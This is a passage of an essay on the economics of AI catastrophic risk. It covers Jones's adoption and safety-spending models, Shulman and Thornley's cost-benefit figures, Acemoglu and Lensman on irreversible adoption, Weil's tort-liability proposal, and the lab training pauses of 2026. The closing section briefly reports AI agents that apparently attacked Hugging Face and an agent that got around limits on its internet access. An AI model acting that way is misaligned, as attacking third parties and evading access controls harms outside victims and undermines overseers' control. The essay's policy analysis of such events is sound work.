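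The more practical weakness is that society in the model must adopt AI now or never. Jones notes that delay could be better if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, and the size of the benefit can be estimated from his numbers. With $\eta$ at 2, 10 percent growth, half the deaths and a risk today of 20 percent, adopting at once yields 80 percent of 458, or about 366, compared with 325 from never adopting. Waiting ten years and then adopting at a risk of 10 percent yields about 394. Waiting is better than adopting at once as long as it brings the risk below about 17 percent. Tom Houlden's online post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to pauses. His code originally had an error in this part. In the corrected version, which he released in August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

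All of this assumes that someone can choose for everyone, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if!" A company that pauses alone can't count on the risk falling while its competitors continue.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the arrival of AI as given. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person.

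How much of that is worth spending depends on what the money achieves. In the model, people spend part of their income on safety for some years, and then either everyone dies or everyone lives on. If $s$ is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = a \times p \times V.$$

Here $p$ is the remaining risk, $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and $a$ is the elasticity that measures how much spending reduces the risk, taken from Parson's correction of Posner's inverse method. The condition also comes from Parson, but is written here in shares of income. Jones first tries low values. With $a$ at 0.01, $p$ at 1 percent and $V$ at 180, their product is 1.8 percent, so a country should spend nearly that share of its income.

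In his main case, which puts no weight on future generations, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, as a share of yearly output |
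|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 percent |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| A year's output removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 percent |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 percent |

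More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's output would remove four fifths of the removable risk instead of half, the best share of output to spend falls, because less money is needed.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, which happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. At a risk of 0.1 percent, with everything else as in the main case, optimal spending is zero.

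The result depends heavily on the value of life, as it did for RHIC. If Jones had used Posner's $50,000, or anything below about $3 million, his main case would also have given zero spending. But Posner's own threshold wouldn't have required the low value at a risk this large. Ordinary values are doubtful for a different reason: at a 1 percent chance of death, willingness to pay may no longer rise in proportion to the risk. Jones partly allows for this, since in his model each further cut in consumption lowers utility by more than the last. A rough version that ignores both this effect and the falling returns to spending gives 40 percent of output instead of 15.8 percent.

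Nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, so Jones's model relies on assumptions about it. Jones varied them widely, and the results make a fairly strong case for spending something if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent, but only a weak case for any particular share of output. Budgets of 8 or 15 percent of output are also large enough to change what people should pay to avert other catastrophes, as Martin and Pindyck warned. Actual spending is far lower. One press report, in DT Next, puts it at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified.

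### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the ordinary methods of American agencies. They cite Posner as a precedent but value lives at the usual rates and cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent over a century. He multiplies a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it ends in such a catastrophe. With 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, the combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. They count only disasters that kill at least five billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent.

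Their proposed program includes new vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for unfamiliar germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
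2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting the whole benefit for ten years at 7 percent leaves $646 billion, against costs of $400 billion. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

These assumptions are deliberately harsh. With a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

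The estimated cut of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the available evidence, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That restates the estimate without adding evidence for it. They also assess the program as a whole, although the case for some parts is stronger than for others. The measures against pandemics pass a cost-benefit test on their own, because Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion and a cut of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of another such pandemic would be worth $32 billion a year. No past disaster provides a comparable cost figure for AI.

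They allow up to $10 billion for the AI part. At their harshest values, it would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven test, and I expect many people who distrust the 10 percent estimate would still accept that the AI part passes.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving the far future out. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as overwhelming might pay scientists to abandon slightly risky work, keep people in sealed underground colonies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund such measures. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

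Some people who care about the far future object that cost-benefit analysis persuades civil servants far more than voters, and that people who aren't longtermists can also find it especially terrible for a generation to end human history. This objection is more about how to argue for a program than about which programs to fund. Shulman and Thornley also accommodate such feelings, since they would let governments fund refuges and similar projects when living people are willing to pay for them.

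### Learning while adoption is still reversible

Neither calculation accounts for learning about the danger over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build their model around such learning, which makes option value relevant again. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new, faster-improving one. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if so, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to go back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

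A sector should switch when its immediate gain, $G$, exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck:

$$G > \mu \times \lambda \times k \times H.$$

Here $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster will come at some point, $\lambda$ is its yearly probability if it is coming, $k$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and $H$ is the loss from being stuck. With each year that passes without a disaster, $\mu$ falls. In the paper's example, $\mu$ starts at 20 percent and $\lambda$ is 5 percent, so $\mu$ falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and about 3 percent after forty. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace.

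Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. A better technology justifies more delay because its potential damage grows with its abilities, while a short wait gives up little when most of the benefits are far in the future. The result holds only if the harms exceed the benefits in the sectors concerned, and it depends heavily on the discount rate of 4 percent. For a sector where the harm would be three times its output, $H$ is about 190 years of output at the lower growth rate and 1,050 at the higher one, mainly because 3.8 percent is close to 4.

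Companies would adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm, and sectors might adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation might be profitable for social media but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but a regulator would need detailed information to set it. A single tax on all sectors slows adoption without changing the order. They therefore suggest combining a single tax with a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record, and compare this to the European Union's stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI.

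In their model, society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes the economist Joshua Gans's reply that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without real use. So slowing adoption makes little sense if people can undo it later. Both sides agree that the case for slowing down depends on whether adoption is reversible. It may be reversible for a customer-service program but not for a system that can copy itself to other computers.

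The model fits extinction badly and is a better guide to disasters that people would survive. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the absence of disaster as evidence that a technology is safer, but for extinction that record is subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to observe a failure. They also assume that a disaster harms only the sectors that have adopted the technology, whereas extinction would affect every sector.

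There is also an argument for moving faster. Jones reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest humanity may be advanced enough to face great risks but not yet rich enough to spend much on reducing them. If so, faster growth might be safer because it would shorten this period. Newer work deals increasingly with the pace itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for instance, is about pacing AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

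### Charging for harm that no court could compensate

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using liability to make AI developers careful. A court can't collect damages after extinction, and Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation. When a system causes harm that a company can pay for, he would therefore have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

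Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. At Posner's $600 trillion, the expected loss is $600 million. Suppose also that the release has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller, related accident. To make the company expect to pay $600 million, a court would have to add

$$\frac{\$600 \text{ million}}{0.01} = \$60 \text{ billion}$$

to the ordinary damages for that accident. If the smaller accident had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, the figure would be $6 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil therefore also wants compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave that February, says that the required cover would rise with a system's dangerous abilities.

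Weil's third element is strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, current American law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and limits punitive damages. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which courts already impose strict liability.

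Weil recognizes that a company could respond to these incentives by preventing the smaller accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the example, halving the chance of a small accident would halve what the company expects to pay, even if the chance of extinction stayed at one in a million. Fewer small accidents would also mean fewer warnings. Weil would therefore allow these damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. A court would need technical evidence to decide that. It would also have to estimate the probability of extinction, which neither judges nor physicists managed to do for the LHC.

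Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax on uncovered losses requires the same probability estimate but can be charged before any accident. Under Weil's approach, a court would at least have a real accident to study. Heavy liability can also suppress useful work. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it appeared that product liability might be extended to them.

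Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers don't bear the risks they create. His case is good for accidents a company could survive, but his scheme works for extinction risk only if a smaller, related accident happens first.

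### Laboratories that stopped themselves

Posner held that scientists can't be left in control of science, and the leading AI companies provided some evidence for and against this in 2026. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training again for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

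So companies with a great deal of money at stake did stop work they considered dangerous, which counts against the strongest version of Posner's claim. But OpenAI first paused only after its agents had attacked another company, and an extinction-level accident would leave no time to pause. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. A pause by one developer doesn't bind the others, so the winner's curse still applies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) had reported that Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Posner blamed scientists' curiosity and ambition, but here competition seems to have mattered at least as much.

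In September OpenAI also proposed writing safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Brookhaven's report on RHIC was much like a safety case, and it needed Kent's outside criticism. Ord and colleagues' rule applies too, and the company that wrote the case is badly placed to judge the chance that its own reasoning is wrong.

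Illinois's law on outside audits partly provides the independent check that Posner and Kent both wanted. How strong a check it provides depends on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether an unfavorable audit can stop a developer from going ahead. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards, but nobody has agreed on an acceptable probability of extinction. An auditor can therefore establish that a developer followed its own safety plan more easily than that the plan was good enough.
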